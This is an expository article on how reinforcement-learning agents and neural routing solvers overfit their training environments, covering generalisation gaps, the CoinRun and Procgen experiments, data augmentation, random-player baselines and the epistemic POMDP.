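# Overfitting to the Training Environment in Reinforcement Learning and in Neural Routing Solvers

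## What it means for an agent to overfit its environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Most agents practise in a simulator, such as a video game, a physics model of a drone, or a generator of delivery problems. An agent has overfitted its environment when its high scores depend on features of the simulator that are missing from the situations its designers care about. For example, it may finish every game level it practised on but fail within seconds on a new one.

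The word overfitting comes from statistics and supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples and can end up reproducing the noise in them. Researchers routinely check for this by testing the model on examples they held back from training. Reinforcement learning lacked this check for much of its history, partly because it is less obvious what to hold back.

### States, actions and returns

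Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, set out the basic terms in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step the agent receives a description of the current situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment responds with a number, the reward, and a new state. One run from start to finish, such as a single play of a game, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come in it:

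$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

Many algorithms multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1. If the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP).

A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights θ. Many algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates the expected future return from a state. A state can have a low immediate reward but a high value if states with high rewards regularly follow it, as described in the textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*.

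Policy gradient methods run the current policy, then change its parameters θ so that actions that turned out better than expected become more probable and worse ones less probable. The update follows the average of ∇ log π(a|s) · Â, where the advantage Â estimates how much better the action was than what the policy usually achieves from that state. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a variant that takes several such steps on each batch of experience while keeping the policy close to the one that gathered the batch. PPO clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 and uses the lower of the clipped and unclipped objectives, so that a larger change does not raise the objective further.

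Both methods maximise average return in the environment where the agent practises. Neither objective contains a term for any other environment.

### Contexts, and the gap between training and test

Discussing generalisation requires a collection of environments. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) formalises such a collection. Its example is a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location and device. Each visitor is a separate decision problem, and a static parameter called the context, which is hidden from the website, determines which problem it faces.

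*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general version, the contextual MDP, which has a set of contexts C and a probability distribution p(c) over them. At the start of each episode the environment draws a context c from p(c), and c stays fixed until the episode ends. The context can change the starting state, the dynamics, the rewards and what the agent observes, but not the set of available actions. In a video game, the context is the level, or the random seed used to generate it. For a system that chooses treatments, it is the patient. For a self-driving car, it includes the city, the weather and the road surface. The car observes some of these directly and has to infer others.

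Researchers then choose two sets of contexts, one for training and one for testing. If R(π, C) stands for the average return of policy π over the contexts in C, the generalisation gap is

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

An agent that averages 9 points on its training levels and 6 on held-out levels has a gap of 3 points. The test is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training on the held-out levels.

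The gap can mislead on its own. A random policy will score about equally badly on both sets, so its gap will be near zero. The gap also shrinks if the test contexts happen to be easier than the training ones, and its size means little if the two sets use different reward scales. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend looking first at test return and using the gap as a supplement. They find the gap useful when algorithm A beats algorithm B on the test set but has a much larger gap. Someone about to deploy an agent in a new setting might still choose B, because its training scores are a better guide to how it will perform there.

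### Fitting the sample and fitting the distribution

Suppose a programmer trains an agent on 200 mazes drawn from a maze generator. If the agent fails on a new maze from the same generator, it has overfitted its training contexts. If it can handle every maze the generator can produce but fails when the corridors are wider, it has learned the training distribution well enough, and it fails because of distribution shift.

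Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, put the distinction into an inequality. Let D be the distribution of episodes that the trained policy produces in the training environment, and D′ the distribution it produces in the test environment. The difference Φ between the average return over n training episodes and the expected return at test time then satisfies

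$$\Phi \;\le\; \underbrace{\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(s^i) - \mathbb{E}_{D}[R]\right|}_{\text{intrinsic error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\left|\mathbb{E}_{D}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{D'}[R]\right|}_{\text{external error}}$$

where R(sⁱ) is the return of training episode i. The intrinsic error arises because n episodes are a finite sample: the average over them differs from the true average even if nothing about the environment changes. The external error arises because the test environment differs from the training environment.

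For a policy fixed in advance, the intrinsic error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes, so four times as many episodes halve it. A trained policy is a harder case because training selected it for doing well on those same episodes. A guarantee must therefore hold for every policy that training might have selected. It weakens as that class grows, but it still improves with n. The external error does not depend on n, so more episodes from the training distribution will not reduce it. The main practical reason to distinguish the two errors is that they call for different remedies.

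The gap also depends on the kind of shift. In a toy simulation, Wang and colleagues disturbed either the starting state or the dynamics of the test environment, by amounts of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The gap stayed between about 0.48 and 0.66 when they disturbed the starting state, but rose from 11 to 451, 8,260 and 73,300 when they disturbed the dynamics. Changed dynamics affect every step, so their effects accumulate, whereas a changed start enters the episode only once. These figures come from an artificial system and would not carry over to a game, but one should expect the same accumulation in any long episode where small deviations grow.

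Experiments with mazes show agents overfitting to their training contexts. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 grid mazes, at three levels of difficulty, with a maximum score of 2.1 in each maze. The best agents reached the optimal training score in every condition. Their scores on new mazes ranged from good to poor, depending on the number of training mazes and the difficulty, and those trained on 10 mazes did badly at every level of difficulty. The researchers then flipped the sign of each object's reward with some probability, keeping the result fixed for each maze. At a probability of one half, an agent cannot use an object's reward in one maze to predict whether it is worth collecting in another, so a high training score can only come from memorising. Agents with small training sets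 still scored close to the optimum on their training mazes.

The number of training contexts an agent needs to generalize varies greatly with the task. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated arm to throw a ball into a box, with a random seed setting the box's position. Five training seeds were enough for the agent to hit boxes in new positions. When the scene contained five boxes and the agent was told which one to hit, it overfitted even with 100 seeds.

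The Atari game Pong illustrates distribution shift. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height roughly indicates the ball's height. Agents trained on Pong learn the shortcut of using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe a modified Pong in which the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This makes the game no harder for a person, but the shortcut no longer works. More training on ordinary Pong would not help, because the shortcut always works there.

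The same team made similar changes to 17 Atari games, such as freezing the traffic in a road-crossing game or shifting the shields in *Space Invaders* by one or three pixels. Every algorithm they tested scored lower overall. To check whether the altered games were simply harder, they recruited 128 people, who each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both the original and a variation. People adapted far better than the agents. SCoBots, agents that work from a list of the objects on the screen, had the smallest drop, about 20%. IMPALA, a method with a larger image-processing network, stayed above the level of expert human players on average even after its drop, which is somewhat at odds with the paper's title.

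The boundary between the two failures depends on what counts as the training distribution. Wang and colleagues class the results on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, as mostly external error because training and testing use different numbers of levels. Kirk and colleagues treat the Procgen games, a suite that includes CoinRun, as drawing training and test levels from the same distribution. A new level from the same generator is a shift if the distribution is the fixed list of training levels, but not if the distribution is the generator itself, from which the list is only a sample. Treating the generator as the distribution is more useful because it separates the failures that training on more of its levels would fix from those it would not.

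### Why testing on the training environment hid both failures

For years, researchers usually evaluated an agent by training it on a game and reporting its score on that same game. When the training and test contexts are identical, there is no distribution shift and the generalisation gap is zero by construction. An agent that has memorised its contexts can therefore score well, because it is tested only on those contexts.

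In 2011, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues wrote in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* that overfitting to data is typically not a concern in the field, because a simulator can generate fresh data for every evaluation. They worried instead that designers who tune an algorithm against one benchmark will build knowledge of that benchmark into it. In the extreme case, a designer could submit a program that contains the best policy from the outset and beats every competitor that actually learns. They proposed scoring algorithms on many environments sampled from a distribution, but warned that this distribution might only approximate the one that matters, so the evaluation itself can suffer from distribution shift.

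A simulator doesn't always produce fresh episodes. If it has a fixed random seed, or no randomness at all, it will keep running the same episode. The original research version of the Atari games was deterministic, and an algorithm named Brute exploited this by searching for a good sequence of button presses while ignoring the screen. According to Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, Brute had at one time beaten the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

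*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) proposed a remedy called sticky actions, in which the environment occasionally repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. This disrupts a memorised sequence of button presses, and it separated Brute from methods that learn to react to the state. Sticky actions are much less effective against memorised contexts. When Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues added them and random starting positions to their mazes, agents could still overfit, and scoring them on the training mazes with this added noise did not reliably reveal it. This makes sense because a policy can recover from a stray step and still do well only on the mazes it trained on.

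The habit of testing agents on their training environments also affected which methods researchers tried. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) note in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers rarely used regularisation, the standard set of techniques for discouraging memorisation in supervised learning. They guess that this is because such techniques bring no visible benefit when the training and test sets are the same.

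### Routing problems as decision processes

The same framework covers routing problems, which look quite unlike games. In the travelling salesman problem (TSP), the goal is to find the shortest closed tour that visits each of n given points once. The number of possible tours grows from 12 for five points to about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20. The capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP) adds a depot, a demand for each customer and a limit on how much each vehicle can carry. The goal is to find the shortest set of routes, each starting and ending at the depot, that serves every customer once without overloading any vehicle.

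A neural routing solver is a neural network trained to build or improve solutions to such problems. Many of them build a solution one node at a time, a node being a point, a customer or the depot. Each choice of the next node is an action, and the particular problem to solve, the instance, is the context:

| | TSP | CVRP |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Positions of the points | Positions of depot and customers, demands, vehicle capacity |
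| State | Instance, points visited so far, current point | The same, plus the load the vehicle can still take |
| Action | Go to an unvisited point | Go to an unvisited customer whose demand fits, or to the depot |
| Reward | Minus the distance just travelled | Minus the distance just travelled |

For example, suppose a vehicle with capacity 10 has three customers with demands of 4, 5 and 3. After serving the first two, it has room for only 1 more unit, so the solver must send it back to the depot before the third. The rewards for a complete solution add up to minus its total length, so maximising the return is the same as minimising the length.

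Routing is a simpler setting than most games. Moves have deterministic outcomes, and the solver receives the whole instance at the start, so hidden information cannot explain a bad tour. New training instances also take almost no effort to generate. A solver trained on a constant supply of them has little opportunity to memorise any, so the main danger is distribution shift.

Researchers measure the quality of a solution by its optimality gap, the percentage by which its length L exceeds the length L* of the best solution:

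$$\text{optimality gap} = 100\% \times \frac{L - L^*}{L^*}$$

A tour of length 8.15 on an instance whose optimum is 7.76 has a gap of 0.39/7.76, or 5.0%. The optimum of a large instance may be unknown, in which case L* is the length of the best known solution or of a tour found by a strong conventional solver. The computed gap can then be smaller than the true gap, and it is negative if the tour is shorter than L*.

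The optimality gap and the generalisation gap are different quantities. Suppose the solver in this example has an average tour length of 8.15 against an optimum of 7.76 on its training distribution, where points are scattered evenly over a square, and 4.48 against an optimum of 4.00 on instances with clustered points. Its optimality gap rises from 5.0% to 12%, so it generalises badly. But its return also rises, from −8.15 to −4.48, because clustered points are closer together and tours through them are shorter. The generalisation gap computed from raw returns would therefore be −3.67, as though the solver did better on the unfamiliar instances.

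## CoinRun and Procgen: how many levels an agent needs

Unlike routing solvers, game-playing agents have often had only a few hand-designed levels to practise on. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues trained agents on a single level of a game modelled on the dungeons of *The Legend of Zelda*, in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies. The agents averaged 6.97 out of a possible 8 points on that level. On the game's four other hand-designed levels, their averages ranged from −0.58 to 0.07, and on three of them they did worse than a player pressing buttons at random.

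The same researchers then gave agents a new computer-generated level in every episode. After 100 million steps, they averaged 4.38 out of 6.87 on unseen levels from the generator, but between −0.29 and 2.49 on the hand-designed levels. The agents no longer overfitted individual levels, but they had fitted the generator's distribution, and the hand-designed levels came from a different one.

Agents need a surprising number of training levels to do well on new ones. In the easiest mazes tested by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, where the maximum score was 2.1, agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mazes scored −0.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1 on new mazes. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun to measure the same relationship in a video game.

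### The CoinRun curves

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of the level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill it on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. Because it is always at the far right, an agent can earn the same score by learning to run right as by learning to get the coin, an ambiguity that later researchers exposed by moving the coin. An episode ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, with two small squares in the corner that encode the character's velocity. A seed determines everything about a level, including which of three difficulty settings it has.

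Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply. They trained each agent with PPO for 256 million steps and repeated the whole experiment five times with new training sets. An episode lasts about 100 steps on average, according to OpenAI's summary, so each agent played roughly 2.5 million episodes. An agent with 100 levels therefore played each level about 25,000 times, while one with 16,000 levels played each about 160 times. The ninth agent played about two million levels, once each.

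The team ran the experiment with two networks. Nature-CNN is a three-layer image-processing network often used for Atari games. IMPALA-CNN is deeper and contains residual blocks, which are groups of layers with a shortcut around them that makes deep networks easier to train. The table gives the percentage of levels that the trained agents solved without further training on the test levels.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test |
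|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solve nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. At 4,000 levels, the gap between training and new levels is still 12 points for the small network but only 2 points for the larger one. The number of levels an agent needs in CoinRun therefore depends on the network and on how large a gap is acceptable. The larger network brings no benefit at 100 levels, presumably because a better network has too little to learn from in so small a set.

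In maze experiments by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, a larger network memorised more than a smaller one but also scored better on new mazes. When trained on 10,000 mazes with randomly scrambled rewards, a large convolutional network reached a training score of 1.6 and a smaller one 1.2. After training on 100 ordinary mazes, the large network scored 1.4 on new ones and the smaller one 1.2. A network that can memorise levels evidently doesn't have to rely on memory when the levels share a pattern it can learn.

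The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues trained the IMPALA network, with an added memory component, on randomly generated mazes in which the agent sees only the nearby cells. After training on 16,000 mazes, the agent solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of new ones. The gap closed only at about 128,000 training mazes.

### Regularisation and added randomness

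To test remedies, the team fixed the training set at 500 levels, where the IMPALA network solves about 80% of new levels. They tried four standard techniques from supervised learning:

- An L2 penalty, which discourages large network weights, narrowed the gap noticeably. The best penalty coefficient was 10⁻⁴.
- Dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the network's units during training, also narrowed the gap, but by less. The best fraction was 0.1.
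- Data augmentation, in this case covering random rectangles of each image with random colours, clearly improved test scores.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer using averages over the current batch of data, gave a significant boost too.

Combining augmentation, batch normalisation and the L2 penalty worked only slightly better than the best of the three alone. Cobbe and colleagues suspect the techniques address similar causes. Enlarging the network further, to five residual blocks with twice as many channels, also helped, but increases beyond that size helped less.

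Added randomness helped more than any of the four techniques. The team either occasionally replaced the agent's action with a random one or increased the entropy bonus, a reward in the training objective for keeping the action probabilities spread out. Each method gave a similar improvement on its own, but the team had little success combining them with the other techniques and could not explain why. The ranking is somewhat uncertain because the runs with added randomness lasted 512 million steps and those with the L2 penalty 256 million. The paper shows these effects in graphs from three to five runs each, with no table of exact scores.

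This result is compatible with the maze experiments, where sticky actions and random starting positions did not stop agents from overfitting. Random starts still raised test scores a little in the mazes. Noise raised them by more in CoinRun, but there is no evidence that it made memorising impossible there. Cobbe and colleagues expect the benefit to vary a great deal between games, and to be smaller in games that are already unpredictable.

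### Sixteen games, and training scores that rise

CoinRun is a single, easy game. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) extended the experiment to Procgen, a suite of 16 games with computer-generated levels. The suite includes a harder version of CoinRun without the velocity squares. In Miner, a robot digs for diamonds while avoiding falling boulders. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys to open the locks around a gem, and in BigFish, a fish grows by eating smaller fish.

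The team trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, the agents strongly overfitted to small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. Larger networks again did better on new levels, while Nature-CNN almost completely failed to learn.

A further experiment imitated the way Atari agents train. The agent always began on the same first level, moved to the next when it succeeded, and had to start again when it failed. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

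The full experiment takes about 24 GPU-hours for one agent in one game. Cobbe and colleagues therefore recommend 500 training levels for routine comparisons, or 200 levels and 25 million steps in an easier version that takes about 3 GPU-hours. Researchers still use the 200-level version, for instance in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). Most comparisons of methods on Procgen thus deliberately train agents on too few levels, so that there is a gap between training and test performance for the methods to reduce.

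The strangest result concerns the training scores. In supervised learning, a model usually fits its training set less well as the set grows, because there is more to fit. In many Procgen games, training scores rose with the number of levels once the set was large enough. The earlier CoinRun paper has exact figures for a harder variant with several coins per level, CoinRun-Platforms:

| Training levels | Training score | Test score |
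|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

As the number of training levels grows, the training score falls at first, as in supervised learning, because an agent can memorise 100 levels fairly well but 1,600 less well. With more levels the score rises again, and an agent that never sees the same level twice scores higher than one that could memorise its levels.

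Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. A reinforcement-learning agent has to find a reward by chance before it can learn from it. An agent that trains only on a level that begins with a difficult jump may never get past the jump, and so never learn that coins are worth collecting. A large set will include levels with easier jumps, and what the agent learns on those helps it with the difficult one. A small set has fewer of these easier levels, and an agent that memorises each level separately cannot apply what it learns on them to harder ones.

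The Procgen paper supports this with an extreme case. For each of eight games, the team picked one hard level on which random play almost never finds a reward. PPO scored 0 on all eight levels after 200 million steps. This shows that a lack of variety can make a game unlearnable, but it doesn't establish that easy levels drive the rise in the larger sets. One way to check would be to add only levels of equal difficulty. Learning speed also matters, since agents on CoinRun-Platforms were still learning after the two billion steps used for the table. With unlimited levels, their scores stopped rising at about 20 points, after roughly six billion steps.

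In practice, then, a low training score does not rule out a shortage of levels. More levels may raise both scores.

### Altering the images

When new levels are unavailable, researchers can alter the images from existing ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested this on three Procgen games without changing PPO itself. In BigFish, plain PPO scored 1.9 on new levels after training on 100 levels and 4.3 after training on 200. With random cropping, it scored 5.4 after training on 100. In the shooting game StarPilot, PPO scored 22.4 after training on 100 levels with patches of the images covered in random colours, compared with 20.3 for plain PPO trained on 200.

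Other alterations lowered scores. Randomly removing colour cut the BigFish score after training on 200 levels from 4.3 to 2.1. In Jumper, where the agent finds a route through a cave-like level, no alteration beat plain PPO with 200 levels. Laskin and colleagues explain that new Jumper levels are difficult because of their layout, and changing the appearance of old levels doesn't provide new layouts. The scores are averages of only three runs, but the BigFish differences are large compared with the spread between runs.

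Part of the harm comes from the way augmentation interacts with PPO, as Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out. PPO weights each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If the new policy receives an altered image f(s) and the old one received the original s, this ratio becomes

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid f(s))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

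Before the first update the two policies are identical, so the ratio should be 1. But if the network gives an action a probability of 0.5 on the original image and 0.1 on the altered one, the ratio is 0.2, and PPO proceeds as if the policy had already changed to cut the action's probability to a fifth.

Their method, DrAC, computes the PPO objective on original images only. It then subtracts a penalty for reacting differently to the altered ones:

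$$J_{\text{DrAC}} = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r \Big( \text{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid f(s))\big] + \big(V(s) - V(f(s))\big)^2 \Big)$$

The KL term measures how much the two sets of action probabilities differ, the squared term does the same for the value estimates, and α_r sets the penalty's strength. The best alteration varies from game to game, so an automatic version of the method chooses among eight during training. It more often picks alterations that were recently followed by high scores, but still occasionally tries those it has rarely used.

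Across all 16 games, with 200 easy training levels and ten runs per game, the automatic version beat plain PPO by an average of 40% on new levels and 19% on training levels. Cropping in every game, without the selection procedure, gained 33% on new levels. A rival method that chooses training levels by how much the agent can still learn from them gained 28%. The automatic version's median gain on new levels was only 18.5%. The average gives extra weight to games where plain PPO scores very little, because a small absolute improvement there is a large percentage.

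### Comparing agents with a random player

A percentage gain over PPO also means little in a game where PPO plays no better than chance. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, checked for this by scoring a player that picks at random from Procgen's 15 actions, on the same levels as the trained agents. The September 2026 paper covers the easy versions of eight games. Keshari trained six networks per game for 8 million steps on 200 levels and tested them on 100 others.

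He also compared two ways of using a trained policy. Suppose it gives left a probability of 0.40, right 0.35 and jump 0.25. Sampling draws an action according to these probabilities, so the agent goes left 40% of the time. Greedy selection takes the likeliest action, so the agent always goes left. The two are nearly the same for a policy that is almost certain of each action, but they can differ greatly otherwise. These are the average scores on new levels:

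| Game | Random player | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same six networks all beat the random player with sampled actions, averaging five times its score, and all fell below it with greedy ones, averaging half its score. Greedy selection isn't always worse, as FruitBot shows, so no correction factor converts one kind of score into the other.

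Keshari considers two explanations for greedy scores below chance. First, an agent that always takes the most probable action may repeat the same mistake until time runs out, whereas a random player would eventually get past the obstacle by accident. Second, the policy may divide its probability among actions with identical effects. In Miner, three actions move left, so another action can have the highest individual probability even when moving left has the highest total. Keshari tested the second explanation by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. Scores did not significantly improve in any game, which favours the first explanation but does not prove it.

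Heist gives 10 points for completing a level and nothing otherwise, so completion rates can be read from average scores. The sampled policy completes about 29% of new levels and the random player about 32%. Keshari trained further networks for 25 million steps. They averaged 6.94 on training levels, up from 4.42 in the shorter runs, but 3.00 on new levels, still no better than chance. The generalisation gap grew from 1.54 to 3.94 because the agents learned their training levels but nothing that measurably transferred to new ones. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so training length was not the only difference.

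A small gap can be just as misleading. When they chose actions greedily, the Heist agents trained for 8 million steps had a gap of only 0.71, but they scored below the random player on both training and new levels.

Keshari then examined the released code of twelve earlier Procgen projects, including the original benchmark and both augmentation methods above. Eleven of the projects test their agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents. In nine, the evaluation code does not explicitly choose sampling, usually because it is the default. Six report a running average of scores collected during training, which mixes results from several versions of the policy. Keshari found no project that measured training and test scores by different procedures, and he does not claim that any published number is wrong. Evaluation practice does vary, however.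 *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) reports greedy scores on the 200 levels its agents trained on, so those scores measure learning and not generalisation.

The main limitation of Keshari's study is its small compute budget. He trained his agents for 8 million steps instead of the standard 25 million, which left them weaker, and stronger agents might show smaller differences between sampling and greedy selection. Six networks per game were too few to tell whether BigFish and BossFight agents beat chance. He tested only PPO, on half of the suite. The result for Heist looks more reliable, because the original Procgen paper's curve for the easy version also ends near the random player's score on new levels.

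Beating a random player is also a weak test. Cobbe and colleagues had used a stricter baseline, the score of a policy trained with the screen blanked out, and the Dodgeball agents that clearly beat chance score slightly below it. These results don't overturn the finding that agents may need 10,000 levels, which rests on much longer training. But the gap between training and test scores is hard to interpret without both scores and a baseline for each.

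### From new levels to new problems

Even a well-measured Procgen score covers only new levels of the same 16 games. Vinitsky (August 2026) argues in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* that every paper proposing a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes a claim about generalisation, stated or not. Hardly anyone needs an agent that plays Atari. Readers care about the result because they hope the algorithm will also work on some other problem, which the paper does not name and the benchmark does not test.

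Vinitsky uses this to explain why PPO is still widely used a decade after its introduction. He argues that researchers have seen PPO succeed in games, robotics and language models, and that a newer algorithm's higher benchmark score gives them little reason to expect that algorithm to work as broadly. He offers no data for this, and PPO's simplicity may also be part of the reason. But his argument fits the augmentation results, in which random cropping succeeded in BigFish but did not help much in Jumper, a game from the same suite.

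As a remedy, he proposes testing algorithms on a very large number of environments, using faster simulators to keep the computation manageable. He concedes that these environments would still be stand-ins for the problems people care about. More environments would reduce the risk that an algorithm succeeds only on a few games, just as more levels reduce the risk that an agent succeeds only on a few levels. But a larger sample of either is not necessarily closer to the distribution that matters.

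## The image-guessing game: why a policy that is best in training can fail

The Procgen results could arise because neural networks learn too little from a small sample, as can also happen in supervised learning. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that reinforcement learning has an additional problem. Even when test levels come from the same distribution as training levels, the policy with the best possible training score can be the wrong kind of policy for a new level.

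Their main example is a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of clothing from FashionMNIST, a standard dataset with ten labels, and guesses the label. A correct guess scores 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess scores -1, and the agent must guess again about the same picture, up to 20 guesses in total. The return is therefore minus the number of wrong guesses.

The researchers trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a method that estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. They gave it the outcome of every possible guess on every training picture, so that poor exploration could not explain a failure. On a new picture, the trained agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until time ran out. Two other agents had the same training score but did better on new pictures. One copied the DQN agent's first guess and then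 guessed at random. The other used an ordinary image classifier and tried the labels from most to least likely.

### Guessing with and without memory

Suppose that, given everything in the training set, a new picture shows a shirt with probability 0.5, a coat with probability 0.3 and a dress with probability 0.2. An agent that always guesses "shirt" is right on the first guess half the time and never right otherwise. With a limit of 20 guesses, it makes 0.5 × 20 = 10 wrong guesses on average.

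An agent that remembers its guesses can rule out a label after each miss. The average number of guesses it needs is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.7$$

The order matters. Starting with "coat" would raise the average to 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.9.

An agent without memory has to use the same probabilities for every guess. If it guesses label y with probability q_y, it needs 1/q_y guesses on average when y is correct. Ignoring the time limit, its overall average is

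$$\frac{0.5}{q_{\text{shirt}}} + \frac{0.3}{q_{\text{coat}}} + \frac{0.2}{q_{\text{dress}}}$$

The q's must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one label to another barely changes the average number of guesses, so p_y/q_y² must be the same for every label, where p_y is the label's true probability. This makes each q_y proportional to √p_y. The square roots are 0.707, 0.548 and 0.447, which add up to 1.702, so the agent should guess "shirt" 42% of the time, "coat" 32% and "dress" 26%. The average is then 1.702² ≈ 2.9 guesses.

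This is only slightly better than choosing among the three labels at random, which takes 3 guesses on average. Guessing in proportion to the probabilities also takes 3, because each term in the sum is then 1. Most of the benefit in this example comes from remembering past guesses.

Once the agent has memorised the label of a training picture, it gives that label probability 1. All of these strategies then guess correctly the first time, so the training score cannot distinguish them. Because the agent never needs a second guess in training, it has no incentive to learn a good one.

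Supervised learning does not have this problem because it allows only one guess. The chance of being right is 0.5q_shirt + 0.3q_coat + 0.2q_dress, which is highest when the agent always says "shirt". Choosing the most likely label is the best rule whether or not the agent is certain, so a classifier trained on known labels follows the right rule on new pictures. It will still make mistakes, but spreading its guesses over several labels would not reduce them.

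### The epistemic POMDP

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent sees only part of the state. In the guessing game, the agent sees the whole picture, which determines the label, so the game doesn't look like a POMDP. But the agent doesn't know which rule connects pictures to labels, because many rules fit the training pictures but give different labels to new ones. This is epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that more data would remove.

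Ghosh and colleagues describe the agent's uncertainty with Bayesian statistics. They start from a prior P(M), a probability distribution over the environments M that might be the true one. The training contexts provide evidence D, which turns the prior into a posterior P(M|D). Each M is a complete environment with all its contexts. In the guessing game, each M is a rule that labels every possible picture.

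The epistemic POMDP is then a game in which each episode draws an environment M from P(M|D) and plays out in it. The agent sees the current state of M but not which M it is in. If J_M(π) is the expected return of policy π in M, its return in the epistemic POMDP is

$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

If the prior is correct, this equals the policy's expected return at test time. The equality follows almost directly from the definitions, but it means that known results about POMDPs apply to generalisation. The best policy in a POMDP generally needs memory, and the best one without memory is often stochastic. Standard algorithms search for a deterministic policy without memory, which is always enough to be optimal in a fully observed MDP.

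A policy can be optimal in nearly every environment that fits the evidence and still be a bad choice. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of these environments and loses 200 per step in the rest, while doing nothing earns 0. Always taking the action is optimal in 99% of these environments, but it averages 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 points per step. Tossing a coin between the two options loses half as much on average.

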